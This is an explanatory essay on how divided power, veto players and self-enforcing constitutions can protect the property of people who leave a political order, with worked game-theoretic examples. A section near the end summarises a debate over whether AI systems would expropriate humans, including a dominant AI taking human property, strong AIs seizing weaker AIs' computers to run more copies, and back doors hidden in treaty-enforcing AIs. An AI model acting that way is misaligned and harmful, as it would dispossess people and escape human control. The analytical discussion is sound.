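# The strong-state dilemma: can divided power protect the property of people who leave?

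## Why can a power that protects leavers also rob them?

In political economy, the strong-state dilemma is that property owners need a government strong enough to stop thieves and enforce contracts, but a government that strong can also take what they own. The American political scientist Barry Weingast gave the problem its best-known modern form in the 1990s. It is especially serious for leavers, meaning people or communities who withdraw from a political order and want to keep their property or take it with them. Examples include an emigrant with a house and savings in the old country, a province that secedes, and a religious community that moves where its former government's laws no longer apply but its army can still reach.

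Leavers face a dominant power, which may be a state, a coalition or an authority backed by AI systems, whose force they cannot match. That power may promise not to expropriate them, meaning not to take their property without adequate compensation, whether openly or through levies, freezes or blocked transfers. Such a promise is easy to make, and leavers can rely on it only if it is a credible commitment, one that others have reason to believe because keeping it will be in the promiser's interest when the time comes. Sincerity on the day of departure is not enough, because the people in charge ten years later may have different intentions or a war to pay for.

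### The dilemma in Weingast and Madison

Weingast (1992) argues in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* that markets need a political foundation that strongly limits the state's ability to confiscate wealth, as well as a sound economic system. He calls this limited government, meaning a state whose institutions credibly commit it to honouring economic and political rights. The working paper traces how such states arose in the West and gives much of the credit to federalism, in both eighteenth-century England and the United States. It also compares economic reform in China and the former Soviet Union, and attributes part of China's greater success to a better political basis for reform. The journal article of the same title (Weingast, 1995) makes a stronger claim about China, that federalism underpinned the country's growth over the previous fifteen years.

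China is the most interesting of these cases because it had no competitive national elections. If Weingast is right about China, dividing authority can restrain a government that voters cannot remove. But rapid growth has many causes, and the owners whose security Weingast set out to explain were mostly people who stayed.

James Madison had put the problem in similar terms two centuries earlier in *Federalist 51* (1788), when he argued for the proposed Constitution of the United States. He wrote that the great difficulty is that a government must first be able to control the governed and must then be obliged "to control itself". Elections were the main control, but Madison also wanted "auxiliary precautions". The Constitution would divide power between two levels of government and then among separate departments at each level. Officials in each department would have the legal means and a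 personal motive to resist encroachment by the others.

Madison also considered two ways to protect a minority from a majority. One is a guardian independent of society, such as a hereditary monarch. Madison thought this precarious, since the guardian may side with the majority or turn on both groups. He preferred the other, a society with so many interests and classes that a majority will rarely unite around an unjust aim. But this protects minorities who remain part of the society. Once a group has left, those who stay may find it easier to agree on taking the leavers' property than on taking one another's.

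### When it pays to protect and when it pays to rob

The economist Mancur Olson used self-interest alone to explain why a power that could rob everyone usually does not, which neither Weingast's nor Madison's statement of the dilemma explains. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on. A bandit who settles down and monopolises theft gains more by taking only part of what people produce each year, because they then have a reason to keep producing. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, called this ruler a stationary bandit. Such a ruler protects subjects against other thieves because he profits from what they produce.

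This restraint ends when an asset would yield less in tax, over the time the ruler expects to stay in power, than its total value, because the ruler then gains by confiscating it. A ruler concerned only with the next twelve months will therefore seize almost anything convenient. Even a secure ruler cannot remove the fear of confiscation by promising not to seize property, since an autocrat can by definition overrule any judge who might enforce the promise, and may later fall ill, lack an heir or face a coup. Olson concluded that an autocrat's promises are never completely credible.

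Olson expected democratic majorities to take less than autocrats because majorities also earn their living in the economy they tax. Suppose the tax rate that raises the most revenue is one-third. At that rate, the last dollar of tax reduces national income by three dollars. An autocrat who receives a third of national income in taxes loses one dollar of revenue from this fall, and so breaks even. A majority that also earns a third of national income in the market loses another dollar in earnings, and so prefers a lower rate.

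### A power too weak to protect

Having the weakest possible power next door can be bad for leavers, for reasons the economist Daron Acemoglu showed in *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States* (2005). He modelled a self-interested ruler and producers who meet again every period. The producers invest, then the ruler sets a tax rate and decides how much to spend on public goods that will make the next period's production more valuable. Finally, the producers can hide their output from the tax collector, for instance by working in the informal sector, but they lose a share δ of it by doing so. They hide whenever the tax rate exceeds δ, so the ruler sets the rate at exactly δ.

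The share δ thus measures the economic strength of the state. If δ is 1, the ruler takes everything and nobody invests. If δ is 0, the ruler can collect nothing in future and spends nothing on public goods. Output is zero in both cases. It is highest at an intermediate value,

δ* = α / (φ(1 − α) + α),

where α is the importance of the ruler's investment relative to the producers', and φ, which is greater than 1, measures how quickly the returns to public spending diminish. With α = 0.5 and φ = 2, figures chosen here only for illustration, output peaks at a tax rate of one-third. The producers would like a state that can take only a quarter, and the ruler would like one that can take half.

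The weak ruler in this model has enough soldiers but lacks a motive to invest, because even a more productive country would yield little revenue. Acemoglu names law enforcement among the investments that such a ruler neglects. In a second version of the model, citizens can replace the ruler at some cost. If replacement is too easy, the ruler again invests too little, expecting to be gone before public spending pays off.

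Acemoglu also describes a way out of the dilemma, the "consensually-strong state". Citizens tolerate high taxes as long as enough of the money goes into public goods, and they remove a ruler who breaks this bargain. The ruler must still keep a sizeable profit, or breaking the bargain would be more attractive than honoring it. Acemoglu suggests that this resembles rich democracies, where governments tax heavily but are easy to replace.

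The model is discouraging for leavers. Whatever stops a neighbour from taxing their wealth also gives that neighbour less reason to protect it, and leavers have no vote with which to enforce the consensual bargain. But the model is a limited guide to their situation, because its producers are all alike and pay a single tax rate, so the ruler cannot single out one group and take its savings. Acemoglu also notes that chiefs, strongmen or landowners limit the state in many poor countries, and the model leaves them out.

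### Why leavers are a hard case

Each of the restraints above works through a tie between ruler and owner, and leaving cuts most of these ties. Leavers stop paying taxes, so the stationary bandit loses the main reason to keep them prosperous. They also lose their vote, so they can no longer help replace a ruler. Any business partners, relatives and political allies who remain now have to defend absent owners, perhaps at some risk to themselves. If the leavers earn their living elsewhere, a majority can ruin them without losing any of the market income that made Olson's majority moderate. Meanwhile, leavers may be unable to move some of their property, such as land or money in a bank that obeys the ruler's orders.

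The closest well-studied parallel is the foreign merchant in medieval Europe, who carried goods into a ruler's territory and could expect little military help from home. In *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, the economic historian Avner Greif argues that the prospect of taxing a merchant's later visits gives a ruler enough reason to treat him well only while trade is small. As more merchants arrive, each one's future taxes matter less to the ruler. At the volume of trade that would be best for everyone, the last merchant's future taxes are worth almost nothing, far less than the goods the ruler could seize from his warehouse.

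Rulers could also take from some groups and spare others. Around 1050 the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged Jewish traders a 10 percent tariff on imports, instead of the 5 percent set by Islamic law, and did not raise it for others. Such selective treatment is dangerous for leavers because a ruler who takes only from them can tell everyone else that their own property is safe. The Jewish traders got the surcharge removed within a year by jointly sending their goods to Tunisia, but scattered leavers may not be organised enough to resist together.

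The merchants had one advantage over many leavers because they intended to come back with new goods to tax. A family that emigrates for good, or a community that wants no further dealings with its old government, offers much less future trade to tax.

### Three ways to break the promise

In the most obvious breach, the dominant power seizes the land, the account or the cargo, or imposes a special levy that has the same effect.

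The power can also block a transfer. The leavers remain the owners on paper, but the central bank will not convert their savings into foreign currency, or the land registry will not record a sale. This may require no new law or soldiers, only an official who leaves an application in a drawer, and the power can always describe the delay as temporary.

The third breach is to withhold protection while others do the robbing. The ruler takes none of the property, but avoids the expense and unpopularity of defending outsiders. Greif recounts that around 1240, in the English town of Boston, a merchant from Flanders complained that a local trader had not repaid a loan. A crowd of English merchants then attacked the Flemings in their lodgings, beat them, and carried off their money, goods and silver cups. Greif points out that such abuses took place even though rulers were relatively able to secure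 rights.

These breaches need different remedies. Seizure requires action, and other people can in principle refuse to take part. Protection requires action too, so a rule that makes it harder for the dominant power to act at all will also make protection harder. Blocked transfers depend on what happens to the property if no one makes a decision. If an asset can move freely unless an official stops it, inaction helps the leavers, but if it needs a permit, inaction blocks the transfer.

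### A worked example

A small calculation shows how large the restraint on seizure has to be. Suppose that leavers have assets worth 100 within reach of the dominant power. Trade with them is worth 5 a year to that power, starting now. The power values a gain next year at 0.9 of the same gain today; this number is its discount factor. Honouring the promise for ever is then worth

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50.

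Seizure yields 100 at once and ends the trade, leaving the power 50 better off than if it kept its promise. The leavers can work this out too, so they have no reason to believe the promise. It becomes credible only if something makes seizure worth at least 50 less to the power. At exactly 50 the power is indifferent, so a cautious leaver would want a larger reduction.

The gap depends heavily on the assumptions, as these variations show. Each changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

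| Case | Value of honouring | Gain from seizure | Extra cost needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Ruler also has a one-in-ten chance each year of losing office | about 26 | 100 | about 74 |
| Ruler cares only about this year | 5 | 100 | 95 |
| Protecting the leavers costs the power 3 a year | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Leavers move 60 of their assets out of reach first | 50 | 40 | none |

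The second and third cases illustrate Olson's point about short horizons with numbers. The fourth is closer to Acemoglu's point. If protection cost 6 a year, more than the trade brings in, the power would not want to provide it even if seizure were impossible. The last case is the most encouraging for leavers, though it helps only those whose property can move.

The example assumes that the power gets the full 100, which is realistic for gold or a bank deposit but much less so for a firm whose value lies in its staff. It also treats seizure as all or nothing, but a patient power could take the assets in slices, each too small to make the leavers stop trading. Finally, it ignores how other people react. Residents who see a seizure may invest less, and other foreigners may stay away, as Edward I of England acknowledged in 1283 when he wrote that merchants avoided the country to the detriment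 of the whole kingdom. The losses from these reactions could make up some or all of the missing 50. Such reactions also explain why a dominant power might want to be bound, because leavers who expect seizure will hide what they can and trade with somebody else, and the power may end up with neither the 100 nor the 50.

The example also treats the dominant power as one person with one budget. Real powers consist of many people and offices, and those who would have to approve or carry out a seizure are not always those who would profit from it. Three proposals for dividing power are meant to use this fact to make seizure harder. The first gives several actors a veto, so that nobody can change the status of the leavers' property unless they all agree. The second divides authority among territories that compete for people and capital, as in Weingast's market-preserving federalism, a federal system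 that meets five conditions meant to stop governments from preying on markets. The third splits the custody of assets, or the enforcement of orders about them, among several people, institutions or AI systems, so that no single one can hand the property over.

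## What makes a promise not to seize self-enforcing?

A written guarantee protects leavers only if someone has a reason to act when the dominant power breaks it. A constitution can forbid expropriation, but judges may need soldiers to enforce their rulings, and soldiers have to decide whom to obey. Many constitutions also do not last long. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, put the half-life of a democratic constitution adopted between 1789 and 2005 at sixteen years. Someone who leaves a new democracy at forty, hoping to draw a pension from it at seventy, will probably outlive the constitution that guarantees it. Alberts and her colleagues argue that a democracy survives only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that every party whose action matters does better by complying, even without an outside enforcer. A promise to leavers has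 to meet the same test, and most of the parties whose action matters are people who stayed behind.

### A sovereign and two groups

Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In its game, a sovereign either respects or violates the rights of two groups, and each group then decides whether to resist, at some loss to itself. The sovereign needs the support of at least one group, so if both resist, the violation fails and he loses power. If only one resists, the violation succeeds.

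The following figures are illustrative. Each group earns 10 a year, resisting costs a group 1, and a violation takes 4 from each victim. B's position depends on whom the sovereign robs, assuming that A resists:

| What the sovereign does | B's income if B resists too | B's income if B acquiesces |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 4 from each group | 9 | 6 |
| Takes 4 from A only | 9 | 10 |
| Takes 4 from A and gives 1 of it to B | 9 | 11 |

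When the sovereign robs both groups, B wants to resist if A does too. But if B resists and A gives in, the resistance fails and B loses 1, ending up with 5. Each group may therefore wait for the other, and neither may end up resisting. The groups have the same interests, and each only needs to know what the other will do.

When the sovereign robs A alone, B does better this year by not helping. B will help only if the game continues and A's help is worth having later. Suppose the groups have an understanding that both will resist any violation against either, and the understanding ends for good if one fails to help. If B doesn't help now, it saves 1 this year but loses 4 a year from next year on. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, that loss is worth 4 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 today, so B resists. The sovereign can work this out and leaves both groups alone, so the limit on its power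 is self-enforcing and neither group has to resist.

The same game also has an equilibrium in which the sovereign robs A every year and shares the proceeds with B. B then gets 11 a year, more than the 10 it would get if everyone's rights were safe. B is also fairly secure from being robbed next, because the sovereign has already lost A's goodwill and can't risk losing B's as well. The payoffs don't determine which equilibrium a country ends up in.

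Weingast applied the game to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, and the history around it includes something like both outcomes. Charles II had weakened the Whigs, one of the two main political factions, with help from the other, the Tories. After his successor, James II, turned on the Tories too, leading men from both factions invited William of Orange to intervene.

### When one group has left

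Leavers are in A's position, but worse off. They cannot withdraw their support from the sovereign because they no longer give him any. B cannot expect their help in future, so B no longer faces the loss of 36 that made B resist. The sovereign can also use the leavers' own property to buy B's cooperation. In the example with assets of 100, where honouring the promise was worth 50 to the dominant power, that power could seize the assets, give residents almost 50, and still gain more than by honouring the promise.

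B may also become less afraid of being next. With A gone, the sovereign depends entirely on B, so B is safer than before. This does not hold if B is made up of rival groups, any of which the sovereign could do without.

In *The Political Impediments to Economic Reform*, published three years before the game, Weingast sorted a country's population by how much the regime needs them. Core supporters can bring the regime down. Marginal supporters provide the rest of the support it needs, so they can bargain. The regime can ignore the interests of supporters it doesn't need. It typically treats everyone else as a source of revenue, and they have no recourse if it breaks a promise. People who leave join this last group, however important they were before. Weingast noted that liberal regimes give their opponents considerable protection, but somebody has to defend that protection too.

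Some residents will still have reason to defend leavers. Suppose a resident owns property worth 50, would pay 1 to join the resistance, and would receive 2 of the leavers' property for keeping quiet. If enough others join for resistance to succeed, this resident gains by joining only if allowing the seizure would raise the risk of losing the 50 by more than six percentage points. People who may want to emigrate, or who belong to an unpopular minority, could well see a risk of that size, but someone who is sure of staying and on good terms with the ruler probably would not.

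### Clear limits and a shared signal

One remedy is to tell everybody in advance what counts as a violation, so that they all react to the same event. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, developed this idea for communities without a central authority that can punish offenders. Ordinary people punish offenders instead, by refusing to cooperate with them or by damaging their reputations. They need an incentive to take part and a shared public scheme that settles which acts deserve punishment. Hadfield and Weingast predict that the arrangement will work only if the institution that states the rules has qualities such as stability, openness, universality and clarity.

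Clear rules would help leavers most against breaches that are easy to deny. Everyone recognises a decree of confiscation, but few people notice when an official leaves an application unprocessed. If a rule counted any transfer still pending after sixty days as a seizure, residents would know when to act. Universality matters because a rule that protects "owners" still covers people after they give up their citizenship, which a rule that protects "citizens" may not do.

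But a clear rule solves only the problem in the table's top row, where both groups want to resist and each needs to know that the other will. It does much less in the bottom row, where residents may know exactly when the ruler has broken his word to the leavers and be glad to get a share of what he seized. Hadfield and Weingast treat incentives and coordination as separate requirements, and they acknowledge that they cannot yet say how to build legal order where none exists.

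In the early United States, a constitutional pact worked among its members but left others unprotected. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, conclude that constitutional democracy there was self-enforcing by about 1800, except over slavery. They add that self-enforcing democracy re-emerged after the Civil War, but only "for white males". The pact coexisted for decades with the total dispossession of enslaved people. Slavery led to repeated crises and eventually to war, but largely because the pact's members disagreed about it. A stable constitution may therefore not protect people who leave unless its defenders are willing to fight for them too.

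It may be easier to make seizure less tempting. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, argue that a durable constitution has to lower the stakes of politics as well as help citizens coordinate against officials who overstep. They examine the takings clause, which requires the US government to pay just compensation for private property it takes for public use. A government gains little from seizing property if it pays compensation, but someone still has to enforce the payment.

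### The ruler and the captains

A whole population is hard to organise, but every ruler also depends on a much smaller group, the people who fight for him. The economist Roger Myerson modelled this relationship in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008). In his model, the ruler of an island collects revenue R a year, and challengers arrive at random, on average λ times a year. The ruler meets each challenger with n captains, the challenger brings m, and the side with more captains is more likely to win. Fighting costs each captain c, and the reward comes afterwards, as a share of the revenue for as long as the ruler stays in power.

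The smallest yearly income for which a captain will fight is

Y = c(δ + λ) / p,

where p is the ruler's chance of winning and δ is the rate at which people discount future income (in Acemoglu's model the same letter stood for the share of output lost by hiding it). The captains' difficulty is that the ruler does not need them between battles. Once a challenger is dead, he can save money by forgetting what he promised.

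Myerson calls a ruler absolute if he deals with each captain separately and no captain knows how he treats the others. Such a ruler can stop paying some of his captains and lose only those he has cheated, because the rest will go on fighting for the same pay without realising that their side has become weaker. Captains who understand this will not believe that he intends to keep a large force. An absolute ruler would be better off if he could commit to keeping more captains than anyone expects.

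He can do so by holding court. Where captains meet regularly, all of them soon learn that the ruler has cheated one, since even an unexplained absence is a warning. They may then all stop trusting him. If the court is weak, the captains cannot depose the ruler themselves, but none of them will fight for him when the next challenger comes. Until then he keeps the whole revenue, which is worth R / (δ + λ) to him. He will go on paying his captains only if this is worth at least as much:

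v(n | m) ≥ R / (δ + λ).

Here v(n | m) is the value to the ruler, in peacetime, of keeping n captains at the lowest pay they will accept when his rivals have m. It equals (R − nY) / (δ + λ − λp).

In Myerson's numerical example, revenue is 90 a year, the discount rate is 0.05, a fight costs a captain 5, and a challenger arrives once every five years on average (λ = 0.2). If both sides have 30 captains, the ruler wins half the time and each captain must be paid 2.5 a year, which takes 75 of the 90. Paying the captains as promised is worth 15 / 0.15 = 100 to the ruler, while cheating them is worth 90 / 0.25 = 360, so no captain should believe his promise.

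A strong court makes the promise believable. Its members can raise a challenger at once, so a ruler who cheats one of them gets nothing, and the condition for a credible promise becomes v(n | m) ≥ 0. A ruler with 100 captains easily meets it. Against rivals with 30 captains, only a leader whose own supporters can remove him can recruit anyone. Myerson concludes more broadly that competition for power favours leaders who accept this kind of check.

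Myerson names Ivan the Terrible and Stalin as rulers who terrorised their own courts. He treats them as exceptions whose rise depended on early supporters misjudging them. He may be right about how such rulers rise, but that would not have made property within Stalin's reach any safer.

### Would the captains defend someone who has left?

Myerson's court protects whomever its members regard as one of their own. If they see some people as alien, the ruler can cheat those people without losing the court's trust. Shared expectations largely determine whom the court protects, and they can include obligations to people outside it. If a ruler has proclaimed his loyalty to a constitution throughout his career, his supporters may react to a breach as if he had cheated one of them. They could come to treat a promise to people who leave the same way if the ruler made it to them publicly and renewed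 it often.

Among people who leave, retired captains have the best chance of keeping their property. Myerson allows for captains who leave the court after receiving their reward. If the reward is an estate or a pension, the ruler can still seize it after a captain retires. But every serving captain expects to retire too, so if the ruler cheats a retired captain, the others learn that their own pensions are worthless. A religious minority that has moved across the border is in a much weaker position, because no captain expects to be in its place.

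*Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers* (Li, Roland and Xie, 2022) models a king's council in which the king can propose to persecute a member and the other members vote on the proposal. Civil peace is secure only if the vote has to be unanimous. Under any other rule, even council members cannot count on one another, because there can be an equilibrium in which every member fights for the throne in every period. People who leave have no seat on the council, so they cannot vote against their own persecution.

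This protection weakens as the ruler needs captains less. With a weak court, the ruler can credibly promise his supporters at most a share pλ / (δ + λ) of revenue. With even odds in battle and Myerson's discount rate, that is 40 percent if a challenger comes every five years, but only about 8 percent if one comes once a century. A strong court escapes this limit only because its members can depose the ruler themselves. If AI systems did the fighting, the captains might be unable to depose him, or there might be no captains at all.

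Officials may also restrain a ruler, since someone has to freeze the account or change the land register. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, show that legal limits can be self-enforcing through the administrators who carry out a ruler's policies. An administrator may refuse an illegal order for fear of being punished for obeying it after the ruler falls, and may be more willing to refuse if colleagues are likely to do the same. This could protect people who leave even when the public is indifferent to them. But it depends on administrators having careers and savings to lose, and an AI system that carries out orders might have neither.

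### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells AI training environments, argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs should be able to earn wages and own property. Owning property would make them hesitate to rob humans, because each AI would fear being robbed next. Even an AI that felt safe would be worse off after a seizure, because others would work and invest less and there would be less to buy. The argument is meant to hold even if human labour becomes worthless and people live entirely off what they own. Humans would then have much in common with leavers, because they would own property but the dominant power would not need their support.

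Assadi illustrates the point with Alaska, where property outside federal ownership is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the US Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win any war that followed. He thinks they refrain mainly because seizing the property would destroy trust in property everywhere. His historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, he said that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent.

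The Russian collapse is weak evidence about leavers, because the Bolsheviks took property from almost everyone, in the middle of a civil war. A ruler who robs one small, easily recognised group does not give everyone else the same reason to stop working. Assadi discusses one such case, in which the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokees in the 1830s and took their land. He argues that this hurt the United States because other tribes then found its promises harder to believe. But those tribes had the most reason to think they might be next, and he does not suggest that white Americans began to doubt their own land titles.

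Filan raised a similar objection. Productive AIs could agree to seize the property of owners who produce nothing, and an AI that still did useful work would have little to fear from such a rule. Assadi answered that today's useful AI will one day be obsolete and will still own what it has saved. If AIs make it normal to take property from those who are no longer useful, they put their own savings at risk. Filan pointed out that this argument requires AI progress to continue after humans become obsolete, though he found that plausible.

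They also discussed a group of AIs so advanced that it would never have to fear becoming obsolete. Assadi replied that robbing humans might frighten the weaker AIs into something like a general strike, or at least into demanding higher wages. Filan noted that the strongest AIs would have a temptation human conquerors lack, because they could seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi thought that the weaker AIs might destroy the machines first. The effectiveness of that threat would depend on how easily future data centres could be destroyed, which neither could say.

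Assadi says his argument fails if a single AI quickly outgrows everyone else, because that AI would have no other agents to worry about. It also fails if AIs can coordinate almost perfectly, since he sees property rights as a solution to coordination problems. He doubts they will coordinate that well, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and an AI that two parties built together to enforce a treaty could contain a back door that one of them had hidden.

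Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address the general argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a single AI may well come to dominate. They also see no reason for humans to benefit even if many AIs exist and respect one another's property. A farmer who takes eggs from a hen does not make his neighbours fear for their belongings. Two AIs could agree to leave each other's possessions alone without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to people who could offer little resistance.

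Yudkowsky and Soares write that AIs may not need to judge one another by past behaviour. An AI might inspect another's mind to check whether it is trustworthy, or redesign itself so that others can tell that it is. Humans could not take part in deals that rely on such checks because they could not tell an honest design from a fraudulent one. They also imagine a city in which mice legally own most of the property and make the big decisions by running over a board. Yudkowsky and Soares would predict that this arrangement would not last, but would not try to predict when the humans would take over.

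The dispute depends on the premise that an AI which watches others rob humans has to conclude that its own property is less safe. Assadi's point about obsolescence supports this premise if the new rule is that useless owners lose their property, since any AI may become useless, but not if the rule is that humans lose theirs, because an obsolete AI is still not a human. Assadi responds that coalitions could form along many lines besides the one between AIs and humans, and that AIs with property rights would have less reason to choose that one. Yet people have drawn such lines before and kept to them for generations, as in American slavery. Mind inspection would make such a line easier to trust, though how well it would work between very capable AIs is still a guess.

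Assadi's case is even weaker for people who leave than for other humans. He expects humans to be safest if many kinds of AI develop gradually inside organisations that people and AIs share, and least safe if they suddenly encounter a separate and much more powerful society of AIs. A community that withdraws from those shared organisations gives up the ties his argument depends on and becomes easier to single out.

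## When do vetoes prevent seizure, and when do they not?

Citizens, captains and officials can punish a ruler who has already broken a promise. A constitution can also require some people's consent before the law can change. In the United States, a new law needs the agreement of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override the president. If existing law protects the leavers' property, anyone who wants to take it lawfully has to get a new law through this process.

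The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as any individual or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. An institutional veto player, such as a president or a legislative chamber, gets this power from the constitution. A partisan veto player is a party whose support the government needs, usually a member of a coalition.

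In a parliament of five equal parties where any three can pass a law, no party has a veto, because the others can always find a majority without it. But if three of the parties form a stable coalition, each of those three can stop a bill. So a sympathetic party in parliament protects people who leave only while the government needs its votes. To count veto players, Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, starts with the institutions, replaces a chamber with its governing parties wherever one coalition always controls it, and then removes any player whose veto adds nothing to the others'. He also counts a court if it can overturn laws on constitutional grounds.

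### How much can three players take?

Suppose the only issue is what percentage of their property the leavers keep. The senate's ideal is 90, the president's is 60 and the assembly's is 30. Each behaves like a single person and prefers outcomes closer to its ideal. The leavers now keep everything, so the status quo is 100.

The senate would like to take a little. Its ideal is 90, so it accepts anything between 80 and 100. The president accepts anything between 20 and 100. The assembly accepts any cut, since even 0 is closer to its ideal of 30 than 100 is. Only outcomes between 80 and 100 satisfy all three, so together they can take at most 20. Tsebelis calls these outcomes, which every veto player prefers to the status quo, the winset.

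Who makes the proposal determines where the outcome falls within the winset. If the assembly or the president can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will be just above 80. If the senate makes it, the leavers keep 90. Tsebelis calls the proposer the agenda setter and finds that it is usually the legislature in presidential systems and the government in parliamentary ones, the reverse of what the systems' names suggest.

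When leavers start with all their property, their protection depends on the veto player who wants them to keep the most. If that player's ideal is *h*, the leavers are guaranteed 2*h* − 100, or nothing if *h* is 50 or less. With three veto players whose ideal is 30, even a law that takes everything could pass. These players would rather leave the leavers 30, so total confiscation would require a more hostile outsider to write the bill and offer no alternative.

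A patient power gains nothing here by taking the property a little at a time. If it takes 10 first, the leavers have 90 left, which is the senate's ideal, so the senate will refuse any further cut. No status quo between 30 and 90 can change, because every move would take it further from somebody's ideal. Tsebelis calls this range the Pareto set, and political scientists also call it the unanimity core.

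### Why another veto may add nothing

The president's veto makes no difference in this example because the president's ideal lies between the other two, so whenever the senate and the assembly both prefer a new outcome, the president does too. Tsebelis says the other players absorb such a player. Adding five more bodies with ideals between 30 and 90 would not reduce what the state takes from the leavers, but adding one with an ideal of 100 would rule out any taking.

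Absorption also applies when several issues are at stake, such as how much the leavers keep and how soon they get it. Tsebelis proves this by contradiction. If all the existing players prefer an outcome X to the status quo but an additional player does not, we can draw a boundary halfway between X and the status quo, at right angles to the line joining them. All the existing players are on X's side of this boundary and the additional player is not, so the additional player cannot lie among them.

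A French president who belongs to the parliamentary majority is an absorbed veto player. François Mitterrand, a Socialist, was not absorbed when he had to govern alongside a right-wing majority, and he refused to sign its ordinances. The majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

A senate, a president and a court may therefore do little for people who leave if the same party fills all three. It would help more to choose one of these bodies in a way that gives its members a reason to care about people who have left. France and Italy reserve some parliamentary seats for citizens abroad, but the members in those seats cannot block a law by themselves.

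Tsebelis concluded in his 1995 article that change becomes harder as veto players become more numerous, further apart in their positions, and more united internally. For leavers who still hold everything, greater distance helps only if the player friendliest to them becomes friendlier. If the assembly's ideal instead fell from 30 to 10, the players would be further apart, but these leavers would be no safer.

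Internal unity matters because a divided chamber can form different majorities. Someone seeking votes for a seizure can try one combination after another, offering some members a smaller taking and others a later one. Tsebelis argues that this is why small reforms can pass in the United States even when the status quo lies between the positions of the president, the House and the Senate. If each chamber were one person, no change could pass in that situation. He suggests that this also explains why President Clinton's ambitious healthcare plan failed and smaller changes passed later.

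Division has the opposite effect when a body needs more than a simple majority. In a hypothetical example, two five-member councils, one whose members have similar views and one whose members are divided, each decide whether to take property from leavers who hold 100. The table shows the smallest share the leavers could keep.

| Votes needed | Members' ideals 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 | Members' ideals 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 |
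|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 of 5 | 30 | 60 |
| 5 of 5 | 40 | 100 |

People who leave gain from a divided council once seizing their property requires four votes, because the fourth vote has to come from a member who is much friendlier to them.

A legislature's voting rule may also be stricter than it appears. If a law needs a majority of all members, not just those present, every absence counts as a vote against. With a quarter of the members away, supporters need more than two-thirds of those present, and with a third away they need more than three-quarters. Such a rule would be a simple protection against takings, but it could delay a decision to give property back just as effectively.

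### What happens if nobody decides?

Now suppose the state holds the property and the leavers get only what it agrees to release. The senate, president and assembly have the same ideals as before, but the status quo is 0. The assembly's ideal is 30, so it prefers any release up to 60 over none. The senate and president would accept even a full release, so the most that can pass is 60.

| Veto players' ideals | Leavers' share if nobody acts | Outcomes that can pass | Likely result, depending on the proposer |
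|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 60, 30 | 100 | 80 to 100 | 80 to 90 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 100 | 0 to 100 | 30 |
| 90, 60, 30 | 0 | 0 to 60 | 30 to 60 |

The first and last rows have the same three bodies with the same opinions, but if the assembly makes the proposal, the leavers end up with 80 in one row and 30 in the other. Vetoes protect the default, whoever it favours. The default is what happens to the property if nobody makes a decision.

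The default also determines which veto player matters most to the leavers. If they keep their property unless the veto players agree to take it, a single friendly player can block the seizure. But if the players must agree to release the property, a single hostile one can prevent that, and the leavers get at most twice the lowest amount that any veto player would ideally let them have. Adding veto players at random makes it more likely that at least one is friendly, but also that at least one is hostile.

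Tsebelis (2002) remarks in a footnote to *Veto Players* that "winset of the default outcome" would be a more accurate term than winset of the status quo. He keeps the simpler term because the default outcome and the status quo are usually the same in legislatures. For leavers they often differ. A temporary freeze on their property may need renewal every few months, so the owners get the property back if nobody acts. An exit permit may lapse, so that inaction takes away a right the leavers now have.

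Vetoes can also make losses permanent. Suppose the leavers have 80 when an election gives the senate a new ideal of 50. The assembly can propose 40, and the other two will let it pass. If the old senate returns at the next election, it cannot undo the change, because the assembly prefers 40 to anything higher.

### Russia's frozen reserves

In December 2025, the European Union changed the default for a very large holding, the Russian central bank reserves it had frozen in member states after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Most of these reserves were at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. The reasons for freezing a belligerent state's reserves do not apply to an emigrant's savings, but the decision rules work the same way for any owner.

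At first, all 27 member states had to agree every six months to renew the EU's freeze on Russian assets, according to the Swedish research institute SIEPS (2025). Without renewal, the assets would be released, so a single government could have freed them with its veto. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says this became a concern when governments discussed using the assets to finance a "reparations loan" to Ukraine, since a veto could force the EU to return them to Russia.

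On 12 December 2025 the EU's member governments adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600*, which prohibits any direct or indirect transfer of the Russian central bank's assets and has no fixed expiry date. Its legal basis is Article 122(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers economic emergencies and allows a decision by qualified majority, normally 15 of the 27 states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

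The European Commission must review the regulation by 31 December 2026 and every twelve months after that, and report its findings. The Council is to wind down the measures, on a proposal from the Commission, once Russia has stopped the war, has paid Ukraine enough reparations for reconstruction to proceed without economic harm to the EU, and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. Before the change, keeping the assets frozen took 27 votes every six months. They now stay frozen without a renewal vote, and a government that wants to release them needs the support of the Commission and a qualified majority.

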